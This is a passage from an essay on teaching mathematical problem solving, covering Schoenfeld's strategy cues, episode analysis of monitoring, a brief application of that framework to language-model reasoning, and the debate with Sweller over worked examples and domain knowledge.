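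2ⁿ − 1 = (2ᵃ)ᵇ − 1

which is always divisible by 2ᵃ − 1. For example, 2⁶ − 1 is 63, which is divisible by 2² − 1, or 3. So 2ⁿ − 1 can't be prime unless *n* is. The cue here is that denying the conclusion gives the solver more to work with, and to notice it a student has to think about what each assumption would provide.

The list that Schoenfeld gave his students in 1979 did contain a version of this cue. It recommended contradiction when a direct argument is hard to begin because there is little to work with, but a student can feel stuck in that way for many reasons. In the 1982 paper he points to a cue that is easier to spot, a claim that something is unique. A student can prove such a claim by supposing that there are two of the thing and finding a contradiction. This would have helped with the greatest common divisor, because if there were two different ones, the smaller one would not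 be the greatest.

Questions that need deconfusion have no symbol like *n* to look for. When Soares asks what it means for a system to reason about the real world, nothing in the wording suggests a method. Any cues in such questions are probably more like the one in the prime number problem, which a person finds by considering what they could work with under different assumptions.

Schoenfeld had also tested whether it helps to teach students how to choose when they already know the methods. Calculus students learn fewer than a dozen important techniques for finding integrals. Most can use each one reasonably well if they know which one to use, but they often go wrong when they have to choose. Take the integral of *x*/(*x*² − 9). The top is half the derivative of the bottom, so substituting *u* = *x*² − 9 gives the answer in a line or two:

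½ ln|*x*² − 9| + *C*

A student who doesn't notice this may split the fraction into two simpler ones, which also works but takes longer, or try a trigonometric substitution, which takes even longer.

In a 1978 experiment, half of a calculus class received instructions for choosing an integration technique, based on a model of how experts choose. The rest studied as usual and developed their own approach from the mixed exercises in the textbook. Schoenfeld reports that the first group studied for an average of 7.1 hours and the second for 8.8, but the first group did significantly better on the test, despite having no extra training in integration. This is good evidence that written rules can teach students to choose a method, at least when there are few methods and each one is routine. There are more strategies for unfamiliar problems, and they are harder to carry out, so a wrong choice wastes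 more work and is harder to detect.

### Learning to see what problems have in common

Less obvious cues depend on what a person notices in a problem. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked experts and novices to sort physics problems into groups. Experts grouped them by the physical principles needed for a solution, such as the conservation of energy, while novices went by literal features, such as whether the problem had a slope in it. *Expertise in Problem Solving*, another study of physics, found that novices also tend not to know when to use some of the physics they have learned.

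Experts may differ from novices in aptitude as well as training, so these comparisons can't show that teaching changes what people notice. Schoenfeld and Herrmann tested this more directly in *Problem Perception and Knowledge Structure in Expert and Novice Mathematical Problem Solvers* (1982). They had students sort mathematics problems before and after an intensive month-long course in problem solving, and compared the results with experts' sorting of the same problems.

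Schoenfeld explains the idea with three problems:

- Prove that two different lines that aren't parallel meet in exactly one point.
- Given 22 points in the plane, no three of them on one line, find how many lines pass through two of the points.
- Prove that a function can't have more than one inverse.

A student who understands very little of this may group the first two problems because both are about lines. A mathematician may group the first and last because both claim that something is unique and are likely to need a proof by contradiction. The 22-point problem is best solved by trying two, three and then four points, which give 1, 3 and 6 lines. The pattern is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so 22 points give 231 lines.

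For each of the 496 possible pairs in the full set of 32 problems, the researchers counted how many students had put the two problems together. They then used a statistical method called hierarchical clustering to identify clusters of problems. Before the course, the students sorted mainly by the words and objects in the problems. Afterwards they sorted more like the experts, by the principles or methods needed to solve them. A comparison group sorted the same problems, and Schoenfeld described clear differences between the two groups in an early account of the results.

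Results of this kind depend heavily on which problems the researchers choose. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer report in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* that attempts to repeat the physics study often fail for this reason. The contrast between experts and novices is also less sharp than it may sound. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people whether pairs of mechanics problems would have similar solutions. Experts relied mostly on the underlying principles but did worse when surface features got in the way, and novices could use the principles under some conditions. A student who sorts problems well may still be unable to solve them. For example, someone who puts the two uniqueness problems together has noticed the right feature but may not manage either proof.

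### Do rules for choosing only move the difficulty?

The mathematics educator Richard Lesh thinks this whole approach has a basic flaw. In *New Directions for Research on Mathematical Problem Solving*, he draws on a review he wrote with Judith Zawojewski to argue that a short list of strategies, like Pólya's, is too general to guide a beginner, but a list of specific ones is so long that knowing when to use each one becomes the main thing to learn. Lesh, English and Fennewald (2008) extend this argument in *Methodologies for investigating relationships between concept development and the development of problem solving abilities*. They think that adding rules for choosing among the strategies just moves the same problem to a higher level, because students would have to know when to use those rules too.

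Schoenfeld agreed with much of this. In 1982 he wrote that a detailed list of all the strategies would be so long that students could never use it. He therefore arranged the strategies by stage of work. Students who have just read a problem consider drawing a diagram, examining special cases or using symmetry. If they run into serious difficulty, they look for an equivalent problem, then for a slightly modified one, and then for one that differs more. At the end they check whether the solution uses all the data and whether they can get it another way. This is still a set of rules for choosing, but students can usually tell whether they have just started, are stuck or have finished, which shortens the list they have to consider.

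Lesh and colleagues' argument holds only if applying a rule for choosing a strategy is as hard as choosing without one. The subsets problem is a counterexample, because students can see whether a problem has an *n* in it without a further rule. The calculus students didn't need a further rule either, since the written instructions saved them time and raised their scores. A rule for choosing can therefore reduce the difficulty as well as move it, and the size of the reduction depends on how easily students can recognize the cue.

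The objection is stronger when a cue leads to a further choice. Another of Schoenfeld's problems is to prove that if

*a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*² = *ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *da*

then all four numbers are equal. Four variables suggest trying two, but many students he watched then tried to prove that *a*² + *b*² = *ab* implies *a* = *b*. For real numbers that equation holds only when both are zero, so it is little help. The useful version is *a*² + *b*² = *ab* + *ba*, which keeps the pattern of going around the variables and back to the start. It rearranges to (*a* − *b*)² = 0, so *a* = *b*. The same idea solves the original problem, since doubling both sides and rearranging gives

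(*a* − *b*)² + (*b* − *c*)² + (*c* − *d*)² + (*d* − *a*)² = 0

and squares can add up to zero only if each of them is zero. The students had the right strategy but needed to see which features of the problem to keep, and the advice to use fewer variables doesn't cover that.

Experts seem to make many such choices by recognition. In a 1980 *Science* article on physics, Larkin, McDermott and colleagues argued that an expert's knowledge must be indexed by large numbers of patterns, each of which leads to the relevant knowledge in a fraction of a second. If so, the series of rules ends in practice, because at some point the expert just sees what to do. But this also supports part of Lesh's case. He stresses that experts see problems differently as well as doing different things, and a teacher can't list large numbers of patterns. Students have to build them up from many examples. The sorting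 study suggests that a month's teaching can begin to do this, at least for problems like those in the course.

Lesh also doubts the reported successes. He notes that they generally came from outstanding teachers with long, complicated courses, where the students may simply have learned more mathematics. He complains that researchers have responded to each failure by adding something new to teach, or by concluding that the teaching needed more time and effort, so that no result ever counts against the approach. Schoenfeld's reaction to the poor results for subgoals partly fits this pattern, since he suggested more practice problems and more detailed instructions. But he also suggested teaching a narrower class of subgoals, which is a different treatment that could be tested separately and found not to work.

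Cues and recognition would not have been enough for Student 6. She knew the strategy for the inequality and had the list in front of her, but she didn't look at the list until she got one of the experiment's timed reminders to stop. Students working on their own don't get such reminders, so they have to decide when to reconsider.

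## Monitoring one's own work

Student 6 had trouble with monitoring, which Schoenfeld also calls control. Monitoring is part of metacognition, a word from the late 1970s that covers both what people know about their own thinking and how they regulate it. Schoenfeld complained in his 1992 review that the word had several almost unrelated meanings, which made it hard to use. Monitoring is part of regulation, and most people do some of it every day. A reader who notices that a paragraph has stopped making sense may reread it or make up an example to test what it means. A writer who notices that an article has drifted from its outline cuts the last few paragraphs or changes the outline.

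In the 1979 experiment, students received a reminder every five minutes, so they had to do less of the monitoring themselves. Schoenfeld also wanted to know what people do without reminders, and whether a course could teach them to stop and reconsider on their own.

### Dividing an attempt into episodes

A written solution gives little evidence of monitoring, because people usually leave out the approaches they abandoned. Schoenfeld therefore recorded people talking as they worked on unfamiliar problems, alone or in pairs. *Episodes and Executive Decisions in Mathematical Problem Solving* (Schoenfeld, 1981) presents a framework for analyzing transcripts of these sessions, called protocols. Schoenfeld was interested in what he called the "managerial" side of problem solving, including decisions about what to work on and for how long.

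The method divides a protocol into episodes. An episode is a stretch of time that the solver spends on one kind of activity, and there are six kinds:

- Read: take in the statement of the problem or go back over it.
- Analyze: try to understand the problem, for example by working out what the conditions imply.
- Explore: look further afield for something useful, such as a related problem or a promising guess.
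- Plan: decide which steps to take.
- Implement: carry out the steps.
- Verify: check the result.

Schoenfeld then plots the episodes against time. Each kind of activity has its own row, and the minutes run along the bottom, so a reader can see how long the solver spent on each activity and in what order. Small triangles mark when the solver commented on how the work was going.

Schoenfeld's episode categories overlap with Pólya's four phases, but Pólya was advising solvers, while the categories describe what a solver actually did, including the detours. They also separate analysis from exploration, which matters because a solver can explore for a long time without understanding the problem any better. Whoever codes the protocol has to judge where one episode ends and the next begins, and analysis and exploration can be hard to tell apart.

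### Students and a mathematician at work

A chart in Schoenfeld's 1992 review shows how a pair of students worked on a problem. They read it, quickly chose an approach and pursued it for the full twenty minutes, despite clear evidence that they were making no progress. When the time was up, the interviewer asked how the approach would have helped them solve the original problem, and they couldn't say.

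Schoenfeld had more than a hundred videotapes of college and high school students working on unfamiliar problems. In roughly 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck with it whatever happened. If the approach is wrong, such an attempt will fail, even when the students know enough to solve the problem another way.

The other chart shows a mathematics faculty member working on a difficult two-part problem. He spent more than half of his time trying to make sense of it, and didn't start carrying out a solution until he was sure he was heading in the right direction. He also kept commenting on his progress. At one point he said he didn't know exactly where to start, then analyzed the problem for two minutes. At another he said he needed only one particular technique to finish, then used it. He had enough unhelpful ideas, in Schoenfeld's view, "to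 keep an army of problem solvers busy," but he dropped them when they didn't seem to lead anywhere.

When the mathematician began, he could readily recall fewer of the necessary facts and procedures than most of the students who tried the same problem, yet he solved it and the vast majority of them did not. Missing facts alone therefore can't explain the students' failures. But he also had years of experience with other mathematics, which may have helped him judge which ideas were promising. The chart can show that he dropped an idea after a minute, but not how he knew to drop it.

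### Why students rush in

Planning seems to improve with age. In a 1979 study that Schoenfeld describes, Annette Karmiloff-Smith gave children aged four to nine cardboard pieces of railroad track and asked them to join all the pieces into a closed loop. She first made sure they understood the conditions. The four- and five-year-olds typically picked up pieces more or less at random and laid them down in that order. The eight- and nine-year-olds first sorted the pieces into piles, such as straight and curved, and then took them in a regular pattern. They were generally faster and more successful. Most studies of this kind compare children of different ages rather than following the same children as they grow up.

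Eight-year-olds can plan a toy railroad, yet college students rush into mathematics problems without planning. Schoenfeld thinks their schooling has taught them to do this. Students taking a test on quadratic equations know before they read a question that they will need the quadratic formula, so they lose nothing by starting immediately. He says that teaching students to monitor their work partly means helping them unlearn such habits. Their beliefs about how long a problem should take probably make the habits harder to change.

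But good monitoring doesn't require a complete plan at the start. Also in 1979, Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth gave people a map of an imaginary city and a list of errands, some of them urgent, that was too long for one day. People's planning was largely opportunistic. They sometimes worked down from a general plan to the details, but a detail of one errand could also lead them to replace the whole plan. Many AI planning programs of the time were more orderly. Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH, for example, started from a general plan and filled in details only when it needed them, which helped it avoid mistakes such as painting a ladder just before using it to paint the ceiling. A student who plans opportunistically will miss new information that affects the plan unless they keep checking for it.

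### Three questions for students

In Schoenfeld's course, students spend about a third of class time working on problems in groups of three or four. He walks around the room as a consultant, and whenever he likes he asks a group three things:

- What are you doing, in precise terms?
- Why? What part does it play in your solution?
- How does it help you? Once you have the result, what use will it be?

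Schoenfeld included the same idea in the outline of strategies he published in 1982. He advised solvers to be able to explain at any point what they are doing, why they are doing it, and what they will do with the result. He worried that without some way of avoiding blind alleys, students might lose the benefit of the individual strategies they had learned.

At the start of the term, students generally don't know how to answer these questions. Once they realize that Schoenfeld is going to keep asking, they start discussing the answers among themselves before he arrives. By the end of the term they do this out of habit. He warns that the change takes most of a semester.

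A problem from the 1982 paper can illustrate what the questions are for. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be numbers between 0 and 1. The task is to prove that

(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − *a* − *b* − *c* − *d*

Nearly all the mathematicians Schoenfeld watched began with two of the variables. Since *ab* is positive,

(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = 1 − *a* − *b* + *ab* > 1 − *a* − *b*

Both sides can then be multiplied by 1 − *c*, which is positive too:

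(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*) > 1 − *a* − *b* − *c* + *ac* + *bc* > 1 − *a* − *b* − *c*

Multiplying by 1 − *d* in the same way finishes the proof.

Most students multiply out all four factors at once and subtract the right side from the left. They then have to prove that

*ab* + *ac* + *ad* + *bc* + *bd* + *cd* − *abc* − *abd* − *acd* − *bcd* + *abcd* > 0

and usually they get no further. Suppose the instructor comes by at this point. The students can easily say what they are doing and why, since the original inequality is true if this expression is positive. It is harder to say how the expression helps, but they may find an answer if they look at it with that question in mind. Only the four negative terms could cause trouble, and each of them is smaller than one of the positive terms. For example, *abc* is smaller than *ab* because *c* is less than 1. Similarly, *abd* is smaller than *ad*,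 *acd* is smaller than *ac*, and *bcd* is smaller than *bc*. Everything left over is positive, so the students' approach works after all. They would have been wrong to abandon it just because it looked messy. The pair who spent twenty minutes on one approach were in a worse position, because they had no idea what they would do with the result.

### From 60% to under 20%

Schoenfeld illustrates the effect of the course with another pair of students, whom he recorded after they had taken it. They read the problem and jumped into a solution that depended on an unjustified assumption. A few minutes later they noticed this and tried another approach, which was also a bad choice and led them into eight and a half minutes of complicated calculations. Then one of them said, "No, we aren't getting anything here," and suggested starting again. They did, and soon found a solution.

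These students were hardly experts, since they made two poor choices and found the right approach late. Schoenfeld cares less that they solved the problem than that they left themselves time to solve it. He thinks that solving an unfamiliar problem depends significantly on luck and on what the solver already knows. Because the students stopped twice, they had another chance to come across the right approach.

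He considers this attempt typical of those he recorded after the course. Fewer than 20% of them followed the old pattern of choosing quickly and never reconsidering, compared with about 60% before. He also reports that students solved more of the problems.

The drop is large, but both figures come from Schoenfeld's own recordings, and his account mentions no comparison group. The 60% comes from a collection that included high school students, who may have been more likely to rush in than the college students who took his course. He doesn't give the number of attempts behind the lower figure, or say whether the people who classified the tapes knew which ones were recorded after the course. The students may also have known what he hoped to see, because he had spent the term asking them to justify their work. The change could still be real, but they might behave differently when working alone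 on something unrelated to him.

### Comparisons with other students

Schoenfeld did use a control group in an earlier evaluation. He wrote in 1982 that he had collected a large amount of data on his students before and after the course. Compared with the control group, they had become better at solving problems and at thinking of plausible approaches. It is useful to measure the approaches separately, because a student can think of a sensible one and then make a mistake in the algebra. The study in which students sorted 32 problems was part of the same work.

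The 1982 summary gives no figures for these improvements, so their size is unclear. The control group makes it unlikely that students improved only because they had seen a similar test before. But the comparison can't separate the effect of monitoring from that of the strategies, since a student who can think of more approaches will do better on such a test even without reconsidering any of them.

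In 1989 Lester, Garofalo and Kroll reported on a study of teaching metacognition to American seventh graders, who are about twelve years old. As Schoenfeld describes it, they worked with one regular and one advanced class for 12 weeks and spent 16.1 hours on this teaching, a little over a third of the classes' mathematics time. The teacher was supposed to monitor the students' work for them at first, encourage them to discuss good habits, and demonstrate those habits. Before starting a problem, the class discussed what it meant. While the students worked, the teacher asked questions and gave hints, and anyone who had an answer had to review it and make sure it was sensible. Afterwards the class compared solutions and related the problem to earlier ones.

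Some of the problems were routine. In one, Laura and Beth start reading the same book on Monday. Laura reads 19 pages a day and Beth reads 4, and students must find which page Beth is on when Laura is on page 133. Laura has been reading for 133/19 = 7 days, so Beth is on page 28. Others gave too much information or too little. These are good practice in monitoring, because a student who starts calculating right away may not notice that a number is irrelevant or that a necessary one is missing.

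Lester and his colleagues concluded that students get better at solving problems only after working on many types of them, regularly and over a long period. They thought that metacognition is best taught along with particular mathematical content, systematically and under the teacher's direction. They also found that it was hard for a teacher to monitor, help and demonstrate at the same time, especially when students were struggling with the basic material. And they doubted whether small groups are always the best arrangement, although Schoenfeld's course depends on them. Schoenfeld's summary of their study gives no test scores and mentions no comparison class, so it is more useful as evidence of what this kind of teaching involves than of how much it achieves.

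A few years earlier, Lester and Randy Charles had run a much larger trial of an approach built on ten specific teaching actions, as Lester (2013) recalls in *Thoughts About Research On Mathematical Problem-Solving Instruction*. Several hundred fifth and seventh graders in more than 40 classrooms took part over a full school year, and they improved a great deal on several parts of the problem-solving process. But the researchers couldn't observe the classrooms systematically, so they couldn't describe what the teachers had actually done. The trial also didn't test the teaching of monitoring by itself.

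The clearest experimental evidence comes from programming rather than mathematics. Earlier studies of people learning LISP had found that the more successful students explained the material to themselves in particular ways and kept track of whether they understood it. These habits might have made them successful, or might just have been common among students who would have done well anyway. Bielaczyc, Pirolli and Brown tested this in 1995 with 24 university students who had never programmed. They taught some students the habits and gave the others similar sessions without this training. The trained students then used the habits more and improved more at solving programming problems.

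This is a stronger design than comparing good students with weak ones, because the researchers changed the students' habits and measured the result. However, the trial was small, and it combined training in explaining the material with training in checking one's understanding. The students were also studying lessons and examples on a topic that somebody had already organized. Checking whether one has understood an explanation is easier than judging whether one's own half-finished idea is worth another ten minutes.

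### Lester's doubts

By 2013, Frank Lester had worked on problem solving for more than 40 years. He was still convinced that metacognition is one of the main factors in success, but he wrote that "we really know almost nothing about what teachers should do" to develop it. He said that hardly any research had shown that students can be taught to monitor their work. He criticized his own study with Garofalo and Kroll, as well as Schoenfeld's research, for offering teachers suggestions with too little evidence behind them. He saw no conclusive evidence for any one method over another.

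That judgment fairly describes what teachers could rely on. Schoenfeld's students did change how they worked, which is some evidence that monitoring can be taught. But someone who wants to repeat the result has to guess whether it came from the three questions, the small groups, or months of practice on real problems with an attentive instructor. A trial could give two classes the same problems and the same amount of group work, and have the instructor ask the questions in only one of them. Neither Schoenfeld's recordings nor the seventh-grade study includes such a comparison. The programming trial comes closer, but it was in another subject.

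In 1992 Schoenfeld counted the seventh-grade study, like his own course, as an existence proof, and called both problematic. He pointed out that established researchers had done the teaching, with time to prepare and reflect that most teachers don't have. Lester thinks teachers need experience with problems and a firm understanding of what solving them involves, but he doesn't think they have to be expert problem solvers, any more than a good basketball coach has to have been a star player. A teacher without that understanding can learn to recite "How does it help you?" and still be unable to tell whether a group's answer is good.

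### Episodes in the reasoning of language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied Schoenfeld's episodes to AI language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hand-labeled 3,087 sentences that one such model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote while answering 38 questions from the SAT college admission test. They used Schoenfeld's six categories and added one for monitoring, which covers remarks like "But wait, hold on." In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) then compared 15 models on 100 olympiad-level problems. They used GPT-5 to label about 411,000 sentences, after finding that it agreed with human labels 86% of the time. Models without this kind of reasoning mostly went straight to implementation. Phi-4, for example, spent 64%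 of its text on implementation and 0.2% on exploration, while the reasoning version of the same model spent 38% and 12%. Even in reasoning models, explicit monitoring took up only about 1% to 2% of the text. In a sample of 500 attempts, exploration followed by monitoring or further analysis was associated with correct answers, while a larger share of exploration overall was associated with wrong ones. Schoenfeld saw a similar pattern in people, but this is only a correlation, and harder problems could lead to both more exploration and more mistakes. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) uses the scheme to check that a method for shortening a model's reasoning leaves the mix of episodes nearly unchanged.

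### When nothing seems wrong

The students who started again after eight and a half minutes had a sign of trouble, since their calculations were getting complicated and leading nowhere, but some mistakes come without such a sign. In research that Schoenfeld described in 1982, Clement, Lochhead and Soloway asked college students to write an equation for the statement "There are six times as many students as professors at this university," using *S* for the number of students and *P* for the number of professors. 63% of them wrote the correct equation, *S* = 6*P*. Across this and three similar problems, more than four-fifths of the wrong answers reversed the letters, as in 6*S* = *P*. The same students got over 95% of a set of simple algebra questions right.

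A student who writes 6*S* = *P* isn't stuck and has no reason to reconsider. Putting in numbers would expose the error. With 10 professors there should be 60 students, but the equation gives 6 × 60 = 360 professors. To catch mistakes like this one, students have to check their work even when it seems to be going well, not only when progress slows.

The people who most need deconfusion are in a similar position. By Soares's description, they talk nonsense about a topic without noticing, and they usually can't check what they say by plugging in numbers. They also can't easily tell whether an afternoon spent on a question like what it means to reason about the real world has brought them closer to an answer, because nobody knows what the answer would look like. Shimi's requirement that the researcher have an application in mind probably helps, because the researcher can then check whether the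 current version of the idea would be useful for that application. This is close to asking "How does it help you?", though a vague application will give a vague answer.

Even a solver who notices the trouble in time still has to find something better to do. One of the problems in Schoenfeld's 1982 paper starts with three positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and asks for a proof that

*a*(1 − *b*), *b*(1 − *c*) and *c*(1 − *a*)

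can't all be greater than 1/4. Working with two variables looks like a sensible start, but Schoenfeld writes that he had found no easy way to solve that version. The version with one variable looks irrelevant at first. It says that *x*(1 − *x*) is never more than 1/4, which is true because

1/4 − *x*(1 − *x*) = (*x* − 1/2)²

and a square is never negative. The connection appears when the three expressions are multiplied together, since the same factors can be put in a different order:

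*a*(1 − *b*) × *b*(1 − *c*) × *c*(1 − *a*) = *a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*) × *c*(1 − *c*)

If any of the numbers is 1 or more, one of the original expressions is zero or negative and there is nothing left to prove. Otherwise each of the three products on the right is positive and at most 1/4, so their product is at most 1/64. But if all three original expressions were greater than 1/4, their product would be greater than 1/64.

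A student who monitors well may give up on two variables after five minutes and try one variable next. She may even prove that *x*(1 − *x*) is at most 1/4. To reach the solution from there, she has to think of multiplying the three expressions, which is much more likely if she has seen a product rearranged this way before.

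## How much depends on knowledge of the subject

A student who has seen a product rearranged before has the advantage of knowledge, and some psychologists think this is the only advantage a teacher can give her. Sweller, Clark and Kirschner (2010), in *Mathematical Ability Relies on Knowledge, Too*, argue that teaching general strategies like Pólya's does not make students better at solving problems. They want teachers to spend the time on worked examples, which are problems shown with full solutions. Sweller is known for cognitive load theory, which explains many results about teaching by the limits of working memory, the part of memory that holds what a person is currently thinking about.

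### The argument from chess

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot tried to find out why chess masters always beat weekend players. The only difference he could find was in memory. He found no evidence that masters looked further ahead or considered more moves. He showed players a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters were about 70% accurate and weekend players about 30%.

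In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test and added positions in which the pieces stood at random. The masters remembered these no better than the weekend players did. So masters have better memories only for arrangements they recognize from other games, such as a king sheltered by its pawns, because they can remember several pieces as one item. Sweller and colleagues write that a master learns tens of thousands of configurations, with the best moves for each, over at least ten years. They conclude that mastery comes from this store of patterns, and that skill in mathematics has the same basis.

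Tricot and Sweller (2013), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Why Teaching Generic Skills Does Not Work*, collect similar results from other fields. Air traffic controllers were no better than anyone else at remembering letters paired with shapes and colors. But when a researcher described several aircraft, experienced controllers recalled 30 details on average, and advanced students recalled 22.8. In a study of soccer, people who knew the game well but had low verbal aptitude beat high-aptitude novices on every test of memory and comprehension.

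These results are good evidence that experts know a great deal and that their knowledge doesn't carry over to other material, but weaker evidence that experts have learned nothing else. A recall test measures what a player remembers about a position, but a master also has to choose moves in unfamiliar positions. Tricot and Sweller answer that stored patterns are enough to explain the whole difference in skill, and that nobody has found another learned difference between masters and weaker players.

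### Strategies that students already have

People do sometimes solve problems that match nothing they have stored. According to Sweller and colleagues, most of them use means-ends analysis, which involves comparing the present state of the problem with the goal and looking for a step that reduces the difference. Suppose someone has to solve this equation for *a*:

(*a* + *b*)/*c* = *d*

A student using means-ends analysis to solve (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *d* for *a* looks for what keeps *a* from being alone on one side and removes it. She multiplies both sides by *c* to get *a* + *b* = *cd*, then subtracts *b* to get *a* = *cd* − *b*. Sweller and colleagues see no evidence that means-ends analysis can be taught, because everyone uses it automatically.

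Tricot and Sweller extend this to all general strategies. They rely on the psychologist David Geary's distinction between skills that humans evolved to pick up without lessons, such as recognizing faces and understanding speech, and skills that societies need schools to teach, such as reading. They suspect that any truly general strategy, including thinking of a similar problem, is so important that humans evolved to pick it up without lessons. If so, students already have these strategies, and lessons in them are wasted.

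The evidence for this is that Tricot and Sweller could not find any randomized trials that tested a general strategy by changing one factor at a time and using test problems very different from the practice ones. In *Problem Solving in a 21st Century Mathematics Curriculum* (2016), English and Gainsburg, who are mathematics educators, also see little evidence that improving general skills leads to more success with problems. One explanation they give is that students learn the strategies as separate items, without understanding when and why to use them. The dispute was already under way in 1989, when Owen and Sweller called the evidence for teaching general strategies "very sparse." *The Case for Instruction in the Use of General Problem-Solving Strategies*, a published comment on their paper, addressed that judgment because several countries were adding the strategies to their curricula.

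The lack of trials doesn't show that teaching general strategies has no effect. Tricot and Sweller say only that, until such research exists, it may be safer to assume that people acquire these strategies without teaching. The 2010 article goes further, claiming that there are "no separate, general problem-solving strategies that can be learned." The evidence supports only the more cautious claim. The Centre for Independent Studies (2022), an Australian think tank, adds that people who praise critical and creative thinking almost never name a general strategy they learned to use themselves. This is a fair criticism of vague talk about thinking skills, but it applies less well to Pólya, who named dozens of strategies.

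Tricot and Sweller also concede that a teacher can show learners that a general strategy they already have will work on a particular academic problem, and can teach them the contexts in which it applies. They count this as teaching knowledge of the subject, but to a teacher it looks much like teaching a cue. The untrained students in Schoenfeld's 1979 experiment, for example, could certainly have counted the subsets of a small set, but nobody had taught them the cue to do so.

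### What worked examples achieve

A beginner who solves an equation by means-ends analysis has to keep in mind the present equation, the goal, the difference between them and the possible steps. In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) cite estimates that working memory can hold about seven or about four new items at once, and think the number may fall to two or three if the person has to do something with them. They argue that the student can't use working memory to learn while it is busy with the search, so she may find the answer and remember little about how she got there. If she reads the solution instead, she can attend to which step goes with which kind of equation.

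Sweller and Cooper (1985) tested this in five experiments on algebra. One compared Year 9, Year 11 and university students. The more experienced students were better at recalling equations and at telling apart equations that looked alike but needed different solutions. This matches the chess result. In the other four experiments, some students studied worked examples while others solved conventional problems. Studying an example took much less time than solving a problem, and the students who had studied examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes.

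Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper give figures for the last of these experiments, which kept study time equal. Students who had studied examples took roughly half as long on similar test problems and made about a fifth as many errors. But they had no clear advantage on problems that differed even modestly from the ones they had studied.

It is easy to see how a small change could matter. A student who has studied the solution above can handle (*p* + *q*)/*r* = *s* by copying it. Now suppose she has to solve this for *a*:

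*a*/*b* + *c* = *d*

The simplest way to solve for *a* is to subtract first and then multiply, which gives *a* = *b*(*d* − *c*). A student who starts by multiplying, as in the example, has to remember to multiply *c* as well. Sweller and Cooper thought students may need considerable practice on a wider range of examples before they arrive at general rules. In this founding experiment, students failed to transfer what they learned from worked examples, just as critics of Pólya often point out that students fail to transfer his strategies.

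The advantage of worked examples on similar problems is real, though its size depends on what they are compared with. *The Worked-Example Effect* (2009), by Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues, used a stronger alternative, solving problems with help from tutoring software. All the students had this help, and some also received worked examples that the software gradually withdrew. In the first experiment, the students given examples reached about the same level of skill and understanding in less time, and the second experiment also found a saving in time. Results in ordinary homework may be less impressive. In *Effects of worked examples and algebra problem-solving skill on error and cognitive load*, a study of 63 algebra students, examples reduced errors during practice only for students of moderate skill. On the final test, they made the work feel easier but did not reduce errors.

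The advantage of studying worked solutions also fades as learners improve. Somebody who already knows the pattern gains nothing from reading each step, and has to spend effort matching the printed solution to her own method. Solving the problem herself gives her practice in recalling that method. Likourezos and Kalyuga use the term "expertise-reversal effect" because problem solving becomes the better way to learn once learners know enough. Kirschner and colleagues accept that guidance loses its advantage when learners know enough to guide themselves. Schoenfeld's students at Berkeley, who knew plenty of mathematics, may have been closer to that point than the Year 9 pupils in a typical algebra experiment.

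### When the facts are not enough

One reply to Sweller is that the mathematician in Schoenfeld's recordings could recall fewer of the relevant facts than most of the students and still solved the problem. Sweller could answer that years of other mathematics had taught him many patterns. That is plausible, but it uses a broader idea of subject knowledge than Tricot and Sweller's. Their example of a domain is the set of problems that can be solved with Pythagoras's theorem, and knowledge of that domain includes recognizing those problems and knowing how to apply the theorem to each. If experience in one branch of mathematics helped the mathematician in another, then what he had learned was much more general than that.

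Foster (2023), in *Problem solving in the mathematics curriculum*, gives an example of a problem for which almost everyone knows the necessary facts. Edward Langley published the problem in 1922. Triangle *ABC* has an angle of 20° at *A* and angles of 80° at *B* and *C*. Point *E* lies on *AC* so that angle *CBE* is 60°, and point *F* lies on *AB* so that angle *BCF* is 50°. The task is to show that angle *BEF* is 30°.

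A solution needs only school facts about triangles, mainly that the angles add up to 180° and that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. But filling in one angle after another, which is what most people try, doesn't lead to the answer. It helps to draw a line through *E* parallel to *BC*, meeting *AB* at *D*, and then to join *C* to *D*. Call the point where *CD* crosses *BE* point *G*. The rest follows in a few steps:

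1. *BE* and *CD* are mirror images of each other, so angle *BCD* is also 60°. Triangle *BCG* therefore has three angles of 60°, and so does triangle *DEG*.
2. In triangle *BCF*, the angles at *C* and *F* are both 50°, so *BF* = *BC*. Since *BC* = *BG*, triangle *BFG* has two equal sides. Its angle at *B* is 20°, so its angle at *G* is 80°.
3. Angle *BGD* is 120°, which leaves 40° for angle *FGD*. Angle *FDG* is also 40°, because the other two angles of triangle *BCD* are 80° and 60°. So *FD* = *FG*.
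4. *E* and *F* are now each equally far from *D* and *G*. The line *EF* therefore cuts angle *DEG* in half, and half of 60° is 30°.

Mathematicians have found more than 40 solutions, and Foster notes that all of them seem to depend on adding a line to the diagram. He calls "draw an auxiliary line" a tactic. It is narrower than Pólya's advice to introduce an auxiliary element, which could be almost anything, but the solver must still decide where to draw the line and how to use it. Foster thinks students who know all the facts and still get stuck lack tactics at this level of generality.

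Foster's plan for teaching tactics is close to Schoenfeld's method of splitting strategy families. Students first struggle with a problem that the tactic will help them solve. The teacher then introduces the tactic, and the class discusses which features of the problem made it work. Afterwards, students get other problems, including some that look suitable for the tactic but aren't. For instance, they can find the chance that two dice total 10 from a table with 36 squares, three of which give 10, so the answer is 1/12. The same question about three dice looks almost identical, but it would take six such tables. Foster bases the plan on Japanese lessons and on argument, and reports no trial of it.

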